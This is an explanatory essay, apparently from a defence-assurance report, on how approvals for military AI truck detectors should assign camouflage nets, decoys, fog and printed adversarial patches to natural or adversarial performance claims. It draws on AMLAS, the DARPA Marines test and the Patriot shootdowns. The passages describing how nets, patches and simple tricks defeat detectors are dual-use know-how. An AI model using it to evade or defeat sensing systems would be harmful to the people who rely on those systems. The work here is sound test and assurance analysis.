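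Developers can reduce these risks by recording where each label came from and treating labels based on appearance alone as provisional. A secondary explosion, a captured vehicle or a reading from a sensor that the decoy isn't designed to fool might provide better evidence. Developers can also keep a test set of real tanks and decoys that people have physically inspected, and add combat images only after the same check. This slows the cycle down, and the confirmed examples won't be a random sample, because tanks that explode or are captured are easier to confirm than those that drive away.

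## Assigning every condition to a claim

A test programme might give an approver one failure rate for fog, another for nets and a list of vehicle types that the model failed to recognise. Each result counts towards an approval only if it supports a claim, so somebody has to decide which claim it belongs to. The approver has four options for a condition that the enemy chooses: add it to the natural claim with an assumed frequency, add it to the adversarial claim, write a third claim limited to a stated list of enemy choices, or exclude the condition from the approved use.

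### Four ways to cover a camouflage net

A hypothetical detector shows how the options differ. It misses 1% of uncovered trucks, and in a trial it missed 45 of 200 trucks under standard military nets (22.5%). Its users can accept missing up to 5% of all trucks.

| Option | Sample claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Natural claim with an assumed frequency | The detector misses no more than 5% of trucks, provided that nets cover no more than 14% of them. | Miss rates for bare and netted trucks; an estimate of how many trucks have nets |
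| Adversarial claim | However a crew arranges one net in ten minutes, the detector finds at least 60% of trucks under it. | A search for the worst arrangement, using real nets |
| Third claim with a stated list | The detector misses no more than 31% of trucks under a standard net hung according to the manual. | A trial of every item on the list |
| Exclusion | The approval does not cover trucks under nets. Users must not treat a road as clear because the detector reports nothing. | Evidence that users can recognise the excluded condition or search in another way |

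The natural claim is the easiest to use because it gives planners a single figure. The limit of 14% allows for uncertainty in the trial. With 45 misses in 200, the true miss rate could be as high as about 28%. At that rate, nets could cover (5 − 1)/(28 − 1), or about 15%, of trucks before the overall miss rate passed 5%.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, developed a much more detailed version of this approach. Two of them worked at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). They divide the possible inputs into small cells and estimate two numbers for each cell: its share of the inputs in use, *O*, and the chance that the model misclassifies a random input from it, *λ*. The overall chance of a misclassification is

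*O*₁*λ*₁ + *O*₂*λ*₂ + … + *O*ₙ*λ*ₙ,

which is the weather formula with many more categories.

The result depends on how accurate the estimated shares are. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the data may not match the conditions of use. They suggest adjusting it with expert knowledge, re-estimating the shares in service and watching for sudden changes. They also assume that the estimates of *O* and *λ* are independent, which they admit is hard to justify. It is even harder when an enemy shifts its trucks towards the cells with a high *λ*. If crews hang nets over half their trucks, the invented detector misses about 12% of all trucks.

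The adversarial claim avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how many trucks have nets. Its weakness is that it depends on which actions the crew is allowed. With enough netting a crew can hide a truck completely, so a claim about "any net" would guarantee nothing. The sample claim therefore allows one net and ten minutes. Even within those limits, the test team can't try every arrangement. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in input can alter the output.

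Mathematically, the third claim is an adversarial claim in which the enemy can take only the listed actions. Because the list is stated and finite, testers can film each item and report a separate figure for it, and users can see what the approval covers. The figures need a wider margin than usual because, if a list has ten items and each has a 95% upper bound, there is up to about a 40% chance that at least one true miss rate exceeds its bound. Using 99.5% bounds reduces that chance to about 5% and raises the figure for nets from 28% to 31%.

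The list fails when the enemy uses something that isn't on it. It can also fail less obviously when an item is loosely defined. A "standard net" in autumn colours may not be the net the testers filmed.

Excluding a condition takes little effort and works well when users can recognise the condition. A commander who sees fog can send a patrol instead of relying on the drone. But nobody can see a netted truck that the detector has missed, so users won't know when the approval has stopped applying.

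The wording of some assurance cases makes it tempting to exclude conditions. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Pentagon's AI office, the research organisation MITRE and Johns Hopkins University, proposes a top-level claim that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk "while operating within its defined scope". A narrow scope makes such a claim easier to prove. If the scope excludes nets, the claim could be true of a detector that misses every netted truck. The enemy can also take the system outside its scope even if its users change nothing.

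For nets, the stated list is the most practical of the four options, because testers can finish the trial and the result doesn't depend on a forecast. It would be a poor choice for dust, which a random sample already covers. The approver therefore needs a way to choose an option for each condition.

### Where existing methods draw the line

Engineers have developed methods for arguing that machine-learning components are safe, and methods for combining safety with security. Both address issues close to the problem of nets, but neither settles it.

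*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the main British method for assuring machine learning, developed at the University of York. The method has six stages, from setting the scope to deployment, and each includes a template for part of the safety argument. AMLAS defines robustness as performing well on inputs that differ from the training data but resemble it. The definition covers environmental uncertainty, such as flooded roads, and variation in the system, such as a failed sensor. A truck under a net fits this definition fairly well.

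Security requirements, however, count in AMLAS only if they influence how the model's output affects safety. Mistaking a civilian lorry for a tank is plainly a safety failure, but failing to notice an enemy supply truck is not obviously one. A developer could therefore leave out the net at the scoping stage, before anybody tested the model. The stages on requirements, data and verification don't mention an enemy.

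One provision in AMLAS suits conditions chosen by an enemy. Hawkins and colleagues want the people who collect verification data to look for realistic ways to make the model fail, and to keep that data from the developers. They recommend difficult combinations that ordinary data would rarely contain, such as a car using high beams in fog, on an icy road, with another vehicle approaching on the wrong side. A military team could use the same advice to justify filming netted trucks in fog, a combination that an enemy may make common.

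Security specialists start from the attacker instead. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) takes an outline safety argument for a device such as a medical infusion pump and examines how each claim would change if somebody might attack the device. It puts the threat model into the description of the device's environment, so that everyone works from the same assumptions. It also divides the claim that a system is "safe and secure" into issues of safety alone, security alone and both. Nets and fog would belong among the issues of both, which would make them harder for either safety or security specialists to ignore.

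The difficulty returns when the paper deals with the future, because it makes separate claims for benign and malicious events. Fog is a benign event that becomes part of a malicious one when an enemy times an assault for it. The paper mainly covers malware, supply chains and stolen information, and doesn't discuss objects that an enemy places in front of a sensor.

Defence researchers Kapusta and colleagues describe a very similar gap. In their example, security testers look only for familiar software weaknesses, while a safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable. Neither examines what happens when somebody alters the AI model's inputs, so the robot passes both reviews. But the researchers' examples of altered inputs are adversarial patches and malicious sensor feeds, so a team could close that gap without testing an ordinary net.

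*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), an earlier set of argument templates for Dstl, mostly leaves out enemy action. It was written with a transport vehicle and a surveillance drone in mind, with only passive defences such as armour. It says the vehicles should be reasonably resilient to hostile actors, but that a specific scenario might need "additional analysis". This limit was sensible for a safety study, but a surveillance drone that looks for enemy trucks would need that analysis before anyone could approve it.

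More recent British publications suggest that the joint approach is still immature. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Security Informed Safety* (2025) offers a framework for a combined safety and security argument because there was little guidance on how to structure one. The British government's *Cyber Security Advisory* (2025) reports that interest in joint assurance had not yet produced useful tools and practice in UK defence. An approver who has to assign a net to one claim or another will therefore probably have to decide the rule for doing so.

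### A default rule

A simple rule would assign a condition to the natural claim only if the enemy cannot change how often the system encounters it. All other conditions would go to the adversarial claim.

Taken literally, the rule would leave almost nothing under the natural claim, because an enemy can drive at night, wait for fog or raise dust by driving a convoy fast down a dirt track. The rule becomes workable if it requires that the enemy be unable to change a condition's frequency enough to alter the approval decision.

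Suppose the invented detector misses 2% of trucks in blowing dust. Even if every enemy truck drove in dust, the overall miss rate would be 2%, below the users' limit of 5%. Dust can therefore stay under the natural claim, although the enemy has some control over it. Stripes can't, because the detector misses 60% of striped trucks and the enemy could exceed the limit by painting only about one truck in fifteen.

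The approver also has to consider the conditions together, because the misses they cause all count toward the same 5% limit. The detector misses 1% of bare trucks, which leaves a margin of 4 percentage points. If nets cover 14% of trucks, they add about 3 points, so stripes could cover only about 1.7% of trucks, instead of 6.8%, before the total passed the limit. If a crew can combine two conditions on one truck, such as a net in heavy dust, that combination needs its own trial.

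The adversarial claim can cover every other condition without a search for the worst case of each one. It can have separate parts for listed items with measured miss rates, limited sets that a test team has searched, and a remainder that nobody has tested. The stated list then becomes part of the adversarial claim rather than an alternative to it.

### Three objections

Critics could object that no detector would ever pass. A crew can always park its truck in a barn, so the worst-case detection rate is zero.

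An approval can still limit which enemy actions it covers. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud use the engineering term "design basis" for the threats a system should withstand. They distinguish these from threats that designers consider incredible or ignore, and from threats nobody knows about. An approval could cover one net and ten minutes' work but exclude the barn. It could also accept a lower detection rate for netted trucks than for bare ones, if patrols watch the same road.

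This reply succeeds only if the approver fixes the permitted actions and the required rate before seeing the results. Otherwise the developers could remove any net that defeats the detector. Some detectors would still fail, as they should, because a unit that depends on a detector alone shouldn't accept one that ten minutes of work can defeat.

Another complaint is that weather would have two owners. The enemy can't make fog more common, which points to the natural claim, but it can send more of its vehicles out in fog, which points to the adversarial claim. The best reply is to accept this and keep responsibility clear by giving each owner a different figure. The owner of the natural claim answers for the average failure rate over the local climate, and the owner of the adversarial claim answers for the failure rate when the enemy chooses its moment.

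The hardest objection is that no list of enemy choices is ever complete. A systematic check can find gaps only among the conditions someone has listed. In one AMLAS example, a road-sign detector has to recognise 43 types of sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction, which makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. A developer can search the data for missing ones, such as a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. The same check on trucks could find that nobody had filmed nets at dusk. But if nobody had thought to list paint patterns, the data could cover every listed combination and still contain no striped trucks.

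Defenders of the rule can answer that it makes somebody responsible for unlisted conditions by assigning them to the adversarial claim. This is better than each team assuming that the other is responsible, but it doesn't show how the system performs in those conditions. If a paint scheme is untested, its miss rate is unknown even if a team is responsible for it, so the approval shouldn't promise any performance against it. The objection therefore still limits what any approval can promise.

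### Two statements from one weather test

Suppose testers have run the fixed-quota weather trial described earlier, with 320 encounters in dense fog, 340 in haze and 340 in clear weather. The measured failure rates are 30%, 4% and 1%. The assurance case can then contain these two statements:

- Averaged over the local climate, the detector fails in no more than 3.5% of encounters.
- If the enemy makes no more than half its movements in dense fog, the detector fails in no more than 21% of encounters.

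The climate average combines the three failure rates with weather records. It is 2.4%, with a margin of error of about 0.9 points, so the upper limit is about 3.3%, which the statement rounds up. The conditional figure combines the same failure rates with an estimate of how long the enemy can wait. The worst permitted mixture is half dense fog and half haze. At the upper ends of their margins, the failure rates are about 35% in dense fog and 6% in haze, so the rate for the mixture is 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 6%, or about 21%.

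Both statements rely on the same trial, so they are not independent support for the approval. Suppose a reviewer thinks each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If they were independent, the chance that both were wrong would be 1%. But if the testers used artificial fog that was too thin, both statements would be wrong, so the chance could be close to 10%.

The solution is to record the three failure rates once and have both statements refer to that record. The weather records then support only the climate average, and the study of the enemy's patience supports only the conditional figure. In their templates for Dstl, Bloomfield and colleagues similarly propose moving the grounds for trusting the evidence into a separate claim when several parts of a case depend on them.

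Safety engineers already record different causes of one hazard together. In *Impact of security on safety*, Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher analysed a self-driving research vehicle and listed an ordinary hardware fault and an attack as possible causes in a single hazard entry. They recommended checking image quality and whether the camera feed was live, which could help with either cause. A hazard entry for fog could likewise list both the climate and the enemy's choice as causes.

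Nor should anyone add the two percentages together, because they describe different enemy behaviour. If a tenth of enemy movements are assaults that can wait for fog and the rest ignore the weather, the expected failure rate is 0.9 × 2.4% + 0.1 × 17%, or about 3.9%. (The 17% is the conditional figure without its margin of error.)

### The eight conditions assigned

The amended rule gives the following result for the eight conditions classified earlier. The limits and dates are invented, but each limit has the form an approval would need.

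| Condition | Owner | Evidence | Stated limit | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust haze | Natural claim | Random sample at different dust levels | Misses no more than 3% | New region or sensor |
| Standard green paint | Natural claim | Random sample of current enemy trucks | Misses no more than 2% | Over 2% of checked trucks have other paint |
| Netting over a vehicle | Adversarial claim, listed item | Filmed trial with trained crews | Misses no more than 31% under a standard net | Six months, or a new type of net |
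| Assault timed for fog | Adversarial claim, limited set | Trial in each kind of weather; study of how long the enemy can wait | Fails no more than 21% of the time if at most half of movements are in dense fog | Start of each season |
| New vehicle type | Adversarial claim, untested remainder | Tests on vehicle types withheld from training | No promised performance | First confirmed sighting |
| Inflatable decoy | Adversarial claim, listed item | Trial with real decoys and correct labels | May report every good copy as real; users need a second source before firing | Three months, or a new decoy |
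| Striped paint | Adversarial claim, listed item | Film of painted trucks outdoors | Misses no more than 69% | One month, or a new pattern |
| Printed pattern | Adversarial claim, limited set | Computer search and outdoor trial of printed patterns | Finds at least 80% with any pattern of up to one square metre on the roof | New model version, or enemy capture of the software |

The new vehicle falls under the adversarial claim even if its designers never thought about detectors, because the enemy decides how many to build and where to send them. Tests on withheld types can't support a promise about a vehicle nobody has seen. After the first confirmed sighting, testers can film the vehicle or a mock-up and move it to the list.

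A limit can be accurate and still be unacceptable. Users learn from the entry for stripes that the detector may miss more than two-thirds of striped trucks. A unit could accept that limit while stripes are very rare, but not if they became common.

For this reason, the green-paint entry expires when more than 2% of the trucks that people check have some other paint. If analysts find four such trucks among 200, the true share could be as high as 5%. At a miss rate of 69%, stripes would break the users' limit at a share of about 5.9%, assuming nothing else had used up the margin. The analysts have to find these trucks in the original video because the detector's reports would understate the share. If the enemy paints stripes on 20% of its trucks and the detector misses 60% of those, only about 9% of the trucks it reports will be striped.

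### Setting an expiry date

An entry can expire on a fixed date or after a particular event, such as a new net design. Most entries about enemy choices need both, so that they still expire if nobody notices the event.

How long a trial result should remain valid depends on how quickly the enemy adapts. If changes occur at random and average one a year, the chance of at least one is 22% within three months and 39% within six. If they average one every two months, the chance within three months is 78%. Results for standard nets can therefore have a later expiry date than results for stripes, which a crew can repaint in an afternoon. An expired result may still be correct, but its condition moves into the untested remainder until somebody repeats the trial or confirms that nothing relevant has changed.

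Earlier work supports the principle but leaves the intervals to the people running each programme. Bloomfield and colleagues warned in 2013 that attackers' growing abilities could greatly affect the planned lifetime of installed equipment. Kapusta and colleagues call for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes to the system and when someone identifies a possible unanticipated risk. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), an account of AMLAS, describes a log of deployment assumptions, including the inputs that the model is likely to receive. The log could include the assumption that nets cover no more than 14% of trucks, which would show when a result that depends on it is out of date.

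Paterson and colleagues distinguish online monitoring, which checks the component's performance while it runs, from offline monitoring, which looks for wider changes that might make the original requirements unsuitable. They mention a system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose use revealed hazards its designers had not identified, such as a correct diagnosis with an incompletely marked tissue map, and this led to a review of the original hazard analysis. For a truck detector, online monitoring might detect a drop in scores, while offline monitoring would include reading the enemy's blogs about paint.

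### What a reviewer should check

A reviewer can start by comparing the operating conditions under the natural claim with those under the adversarial claim. Both sets should come from the same version of one document. Suppose both claims cover "daylight", but the ordinary tests run from sunrise to sunset and the attack tests take place only around noon. A striped truck at dusk would appear to fall under the adversarial claim, but no attack test would have covered it. Kapusta and colleagues note that even simple terms such as "model" can mean very different things in different fields. The Center for a New American Security's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends that the Pentagon give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools, which might include shared models of the environment and of enemy threats. Such tools would make these mismatches less likely, but reviewers would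 still need to check the definitions.

The reviewer should then trace every exclusion. If the natural claim excludes "deliberate concealment", the adversarial claim has to include it, or the approval has to list it as a gap that users have accepted. If the adversarial claim covers only "computed attacks", neither claim covers an ordinary camouflage net. The reviewer also has to trace the adversarial claim's exclusions, because attack testers may leave out "normal weather" on the assumption that the ordinary tests cover an assault in fog.

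A useful technique from Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues is to write down "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false or its support inadequate. For example, "Crews can hang more nets after the trial" is a defeater for a natural claim with an assumed frequency. The reviewer can trace each defeater through the case to a measured limit, an expiry condition or an accepted exclusion. If it leads to none of these, the case has a gap.

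Finally, the approval should name the person responsible for the remainder, because a requirement that nobody is responsible for is easily lost. In an exercise described in the *Cyber Security Advisory*, a contractor wrote requirements for a small piece of software that tracked deliveries by a military drone. One was that the drone should detect false GPS signals, which was outside the software's scope but probably within that of a related project. The *Cyber Security Advisory* warns that such requirements might be lost while the scope of related projects is still changing, and recommends a procedure for passing them on. Some requirements also seem to have gone unnoticed because several team members were contributing to the requirements-analysis software at the same time.

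A report of a new paint scheme could get lost in the same way if the ordinary testers sent it to a security team whose contract covered only computed patterns. Kapusta and colleagues' process doesn't specify who should do each job, so the approval has to. The named person needs the authority to order a trial and to suspend the affected use during it. The approval should also name a successor, since the detector may well still be in service after its first owner leaves the post.

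## When neither claim covers the case

A reviewer who traces every exclusion through an approval will sometimes find a condition that neither claim covers. The default rule assigns that condition to the untested part of the adversarial claim, but the approval may not mention it at all. Such gaps arise in at least three ways, and each leaves a different sign in the documents.

### Three ways a gap arises

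Each test team may assume that the other is testing the condition. The wording of DoD Manual 5000.101 makes this mistake easy to make with camouflage nets. The sign is that one test plan refers a condition to the other team, but that team's plan doesn't cover it. For example, one plan refers "deliberate concealment" to the security team, whose own plan contains no nets, paint or decoys.

The same gap is harder to see when one team supplies the other with a list of threats. The National Academies chapter for the Air Force lists camouflage, concealment and deception as physical ways to attack an AI system. According to the chapter, testers will work from the threats that red teams have uncovered, which requires a very close relationship between the two. A red team of software specialists will probably uncover software threats, and testers who keep to its list will then not try a physical attack,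 such as hanging a camouflage net. A reviewer can check for this gap by looking for physical objects on the list.

In other approvals, the claim names a condition that the evidence doesn't cover. A developer might claim that a detector finds vehicles under netting and cite a test on the images that Stein and colleagues collected. Their 141 real photographs of netted vehicles are ground-level close-ups, which are weak evidence of how the detector would perform from a drone. To find such gaps, the reviewer checks each condition in the claim against the test log, noting the number of independent trials, the distances and angles, and whether the nets were real.

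*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples of this mismatch involving small drones. In one, a team concludes that a battery will last an eight-minute flight because it lasted two one-minute flights. In another, the tests used to set a maximum wind speed did not include turbulence. The taxonomy draws on only six safety arguments, so it is more useful as a checklist than as a guide to how common each mistake is.

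Evidence can also fall short when two conditions occur together. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) examined printed patches on the hulls of sea drones. An attacker with full knowledge of the camera software could make a small detector miss 18% of the vessels and a large one miss 23%. Severe glare and spray raised the miss rate by up to 22 percentage points. An attack test in clear, calm conditions would therefore provide little evidence about patches in spray, and a weather test without patches would not supply what is missing. The exact figures are uncertain because each rate comes from fewer than 40 images.

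Finally, the coverage may have been adequate at approval, but the enemy has since changed. Todd Humphreys said in the Radionavigation Lab note that any specific paint job would have a "brief shelf life". Comparing dates can reveal this gap. If the newest enemy trucks in the test images date from April and intelligence reports of stripes begin in late May, the approval has a gap, even if it has not expired and no drift alarm has gone off.

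### An invented programme without a netting trial

In this invented example, an army buys a detector for its drones to find enemy supply trucks. The ordinary testers fly 1,000 independent passes over trucks on roads and in lay-bys, and the detector misses 10. Their report gives a natural miss rate of 1%, with a 95% upper confidence limit of about 2%. It excludes deliberate concealment and refers readers to the security team for that.

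The security team's contract covers "adversarial attacks on the model". Its engineers spend six weeks optimising printed patches of up to one square metre for the roof of a truck. The detector still finds 84% of the trucks when they carry the most effective patch, so it meets the 80% requirement. Neither team tests it on trucks covered with camouflage nets.

The approver summarizes both reports for the commander, telling him that the detector misses about 1% of vehicles in representative conditions and that it meets the requirement for robustness against adversarial attack. Both statements are true. The commander infers that the drones will find 99 trucks in 100 on an ordinary day, and at least 80 in 100 if the enemy tries to hide them. The second inference is wrong because "adversarial attack" meant only a printed patch, but the summary doesn't include that definition.

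About 50 trucks stop in the lay-bys each day. For the first few weeks the drones' detector finds nearly all of them, as promised. Then the enemy's crews start parking under nets. Suppose the detector misses 60% of netted trucks, a figure that nobody on the commander's side has measured. The daily count falls from about 50 to 20. The commander could easily conclude that his strikes have driven the trucks away, because the count would fall the same way if the enemy sent fewer trucks.

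The mistake becomes more dangerous when he relies on an empty screen. Suppose he wants to send a patrol past a lay-by where an enemy truck, with soldiers aboard, is present half the time. If the detector's miss rate is *m* and it raises no false alarms, the chance that the truck is there when the drone reports nothing is

0.5*m* / (0.5*m* + 0.5) = *m* / (1 + *m*).

The chance is about 1% if the miss rate is 1%, and about 17% if it is 20%, which the commander takes to be the worst case. At the true miss rate for netted trucks, the chance is 37.5%.

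A small trial would have revealed the problem. If testers had flown the drone over 20 trucks under separately hung nets, the detector would almost certainly have missed at least five of them. The chance of fewer misses is about 1 in 3,000.

### Marines and a detection robot

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran a real test of this kind in its Squad X programme. The defence analyst Paul Scharre describes it in his book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023) retells it. The engineers wanted a system that could detect people approaching a squad, so they had Marines walk around in front of it for six days to collect training data.

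On the seventh day, the Marines tried to reach the robot and touch it without being detected. Two of them somersaulted for 300 metres. Two more hid under a cardboard box and could be heard giggling. Another stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he walked. Phil Root, a DARPA official, told Scharre that the system detected none of the eight.

The story is good evidence that people can find a detector's weaknesses quickly and without computing anything. A random sample of people walking would have contained no somersaults, and a test with optimised patches would not have contained a cardboard box. The training sessions did give the Marines a good idea of what the system had seen, which is an advantage an enemy might lack.

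But the published account doesn't report how many Marines the system would have detected that day if they had just walked up to it. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the failure the tricks caused. Eight people are also a small sample, and at least four of them worked in pairs. Scharre cautioned that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023, and detectors have improved a great deal since then.

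The system was still experimental, so this was not a failed approval either. DARPA let the Marines try whatever they liked before anyone's safety depended on the result, and the invented programme should have tested nets at the same stage.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Defense Science Board (2005) judged the Patriot air-defence system's defence against missiles during the invasion of Iraq a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. But it also shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. These shootdowns involved no machine learning and no known enemy deception, so they help to separate problems of approval from problems peculiar to AI.

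The error rate depends on what one counts. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and around 60 Patriot units were in the field, so the board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. Two errors in two million observations would be a rate of one in a million. By the rule of three, testers would need three million trials without an error to show that a rate was below that. But *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, counts only 11 engagements, and the two errors were 18% of those.

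The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's software, displays and procedures were a "poor match" to the conditions in Iraq. They relied heavily on automation, which suited a massed missile attack, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged. Evidence that the system could defeat missiles therefore did not show whether it could avoid firing on friendly aircraft.

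The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the report of Britain's inquiry, says that Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The classification rules were very broad because engineers had based them on such missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent towards base. The inquiry concluded that the rules should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat.

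That finding limits where Manual 5000.99's advice to consider whole families of threats applies. A broad family helps testers decide what to try against a detector, but in a rule for deciding what to shoot, each additional type of threat makes it easier for a friendly aircraft to count as a threat.

*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) quotes Scharre's account that operational tests had already identified the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but that nobody had corrected it or included it in operator training. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that the system for identifying friendly aircraft by coded radio replies had performed badly in many exercises and nobody had properly fixed it.

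The shootdowns can't be blamed on testing alone. The British inquiry concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault unknown to its crew. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a second identification mode, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The case therefore supports the narrower point that finding a weakness in a test doesn't protect anyone if the people using the system don't hear about it.

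### Missed targets, wasted weapons and wrong targets

An untested condition can cause three kinds of harm, which an approver should record separately because they fall on different people. A missed target mainly endangers the side using the detector, as with the patrol sent past the netted truck. A weapon wasted on a decoy costs money and leaves fewer weapons for real targets. A strike on the wrong target can kill civilians or friendly troops.

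The harms can overlap. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024), Jonathan Kwik, a legal researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, points out that an enemy who wants to divert fire may not care whether it lands on a bus or a tree, as long as its own tanks survive. He calls such an enemy "agnostic" about the false target.

Reducing one harm can increase another. Suppose the army in the invented programme responds to the nets by lowering the detector's threshold. The miss rate for netted trucks falls from 60% to 30%, but false reports rise from 2 to 10 per hour of flight. If the drones fly 500 hours a week and operators wrongly approve 1 in 100 false reports, mistaken approvals rise from 10 to 50 a week. Some of the approved targets could be farm lorries under shade netting.

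The user may also lose the system altogether. Kwik describes countermeasures whose only purpose is to make a system so unreliable that its owner withdraws it. Patriot was withdrawn without enemy action. After the second shootdown, the US Air Force removed the Patriot units' authority to fire even in self-defence, which Hawley says effectively took them out of the fight.

### The law on ruses

Camouflage and decoys are generally lawful. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions permits ruses of war and gives both as examples. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Red Cross's study of customary law, which Kwik cites, also treats ruses as lawful unless they break another rule.

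The main limits concern protected people and symbols. An enemy may hide a truck under a net but not under a false red cross. It may not use civilians as shields. It also may not pretend to have protected status in order to kill, injure or capture an opponent, which lawyers call perfidy. Kwik considers the harder case of a pattern on soldiers' uniforms that makes software label them as civilians. He leans towards thinking that only a person can be deceived in the legal sense, so fooling the software alone would not be perfidy. The argument for perfidy is stronger if the false label leads a human operator to hold fire.

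The attacker keeps all its duties when the enemy uses a ruse. It must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and take feasible precautions, including checking that the target is military. These duties remain even if the enemy broke the law by using civilians as shields. If a drone hits a farmhouse because of a decoy, the strike is normally still an attack by the side that launched the drone.

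The law does not require a perfect detector. Kwik argues that users must keep monitoring their detector and make it resilient, but that they are responsible only for countermeasures they could foresee and identify. That duty may not cover a pattern too subtle for a person to see. But armies have used nets and inflatable tanks for generations, so an army that never tested its detector against them would have a weak case that it could not have foreseen their use.

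Lawyers disagree about when the enemy also takes on an attacker's duties. The *Oslo Manual*, a non-binding text that experts published in 2020, assigns those duties to a hacker who interferes with an opponent's weapon intending it to strike civilians, but not to one who merely foresees that it will strike indiscriminately. For countermeasures aimed at AI, Kwik would also assign them when the enemy could reasonably foresee the harm. A pattern that made a drone falsely detect tanks in a crowded street could then count as the enemy's attack. This is a proposal, not settled law, and the drone's owner would still have to take precautions.

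False reports are legally more urgent for an approver than misses. Overlooking a netted truck does not normally break a duty to civilians, but attacking a farm truck because nobody checked the report could.

### What an approver can do about a gap

The best response to an untested net is usually to test it. Until then, the approver can use one or more of the following measures.

| Response | Main cost | Weak point |
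|---|---|---|
| Restrict the use | The unit loses some of the system's value | Users may not know when the restriction applies |
| Require a second sensor | More equipment and more alerts | Both sensors may fail, or the second may not identify the object |
| Require a person to confirm | Time and training | The person may see only what the software reports |
| Approve for a short period | Repeated trials | The enemy can change the day after a trial |
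| Record the risk as unknown | The approver accepts a risk without a figure for it | The record protects nobody who hasn't read it |

A restriction on nets should apply to the conclusions that users draw, since they can't see the nets the detector has missed. The commander in the example could still act on the trucks that the drones found and the operators checked, but could not treat an empty screen as grounds for sending a patrol. This sacrifices much less than withdrawing the system would. When Patriot units had to wait for Air Force permission, they often had too little time to stop a ballistic missile. Hawley notes that, luckily, Iraq had no more missiles to fire. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

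A second sensor helps most when a countermeasure affects only the first. In the sea-drone study, a vessel the camera missed would still have left a radar track, and a check for tracks without a matching camera detection would have flagged it. The researchers assumed this check would work but did not test it. The flag also shows only that something is there. On land, where tractors and civilian cars would produce many unmatched tracks, operators might start to ignore the flags.

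Human confirmation does little to catch targets the system misses unless somebody also watches the original video, and it can even fail to stop the system from firing at the wrong target. After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that people could check again before firing. According to Hawley, interference produced a false missile track about a week later. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as a launcher was ready, and the missile hit the F/A-18. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

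The Defense Science Board still recommended giving operators more control. Ding doubts that this would have helped much, because the crews had very little time to overrule the software and very little information to go on. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. But the Ministry of Defence inquiry found that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Waiting is also much easier when the target is a parked truck, so Ding's objection is weaker for a truck detector than for a missile defence system.

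A short approval limits how long an outdated result stays in use. Suppose the enemy changes its countermeasures at random, once every 60 days on average, and each renewal includes a trial against the current ones. On average, a 90-day approval will be out of date for about 48% of its life, a 30-day approval for about 21%, and a one-week approval for about 6%. But weekly trials may be impossible to staff, and officials short of time may renew the approval without a new trial, which removes the benefit.

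Recording the risk as unknown takes the least effort of any measure. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for anything that could undermine a safety claim, with 16 requirements drawn from 46 papers. Each record should state, among other things, where the problem applies, how serious it could be, what would trigger a new assessment and what risk remains. The researchers have tried the cards on two example systems but have not yet studied whether reviewers make better decisions with them.

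For the invented programme, the card could state that no one has tested the detector on trucks under nets, so its miss rate there is unknown, and that users must not treat an empty screen as evidence of an empty lay-by. The first sighting of a netted truck in the video could trigger a new assessment. The approver should put the same warning in the commander's two-sentence summary and in the operators' training, because the Patriot crews had no such warning about a risk that testers had already found.
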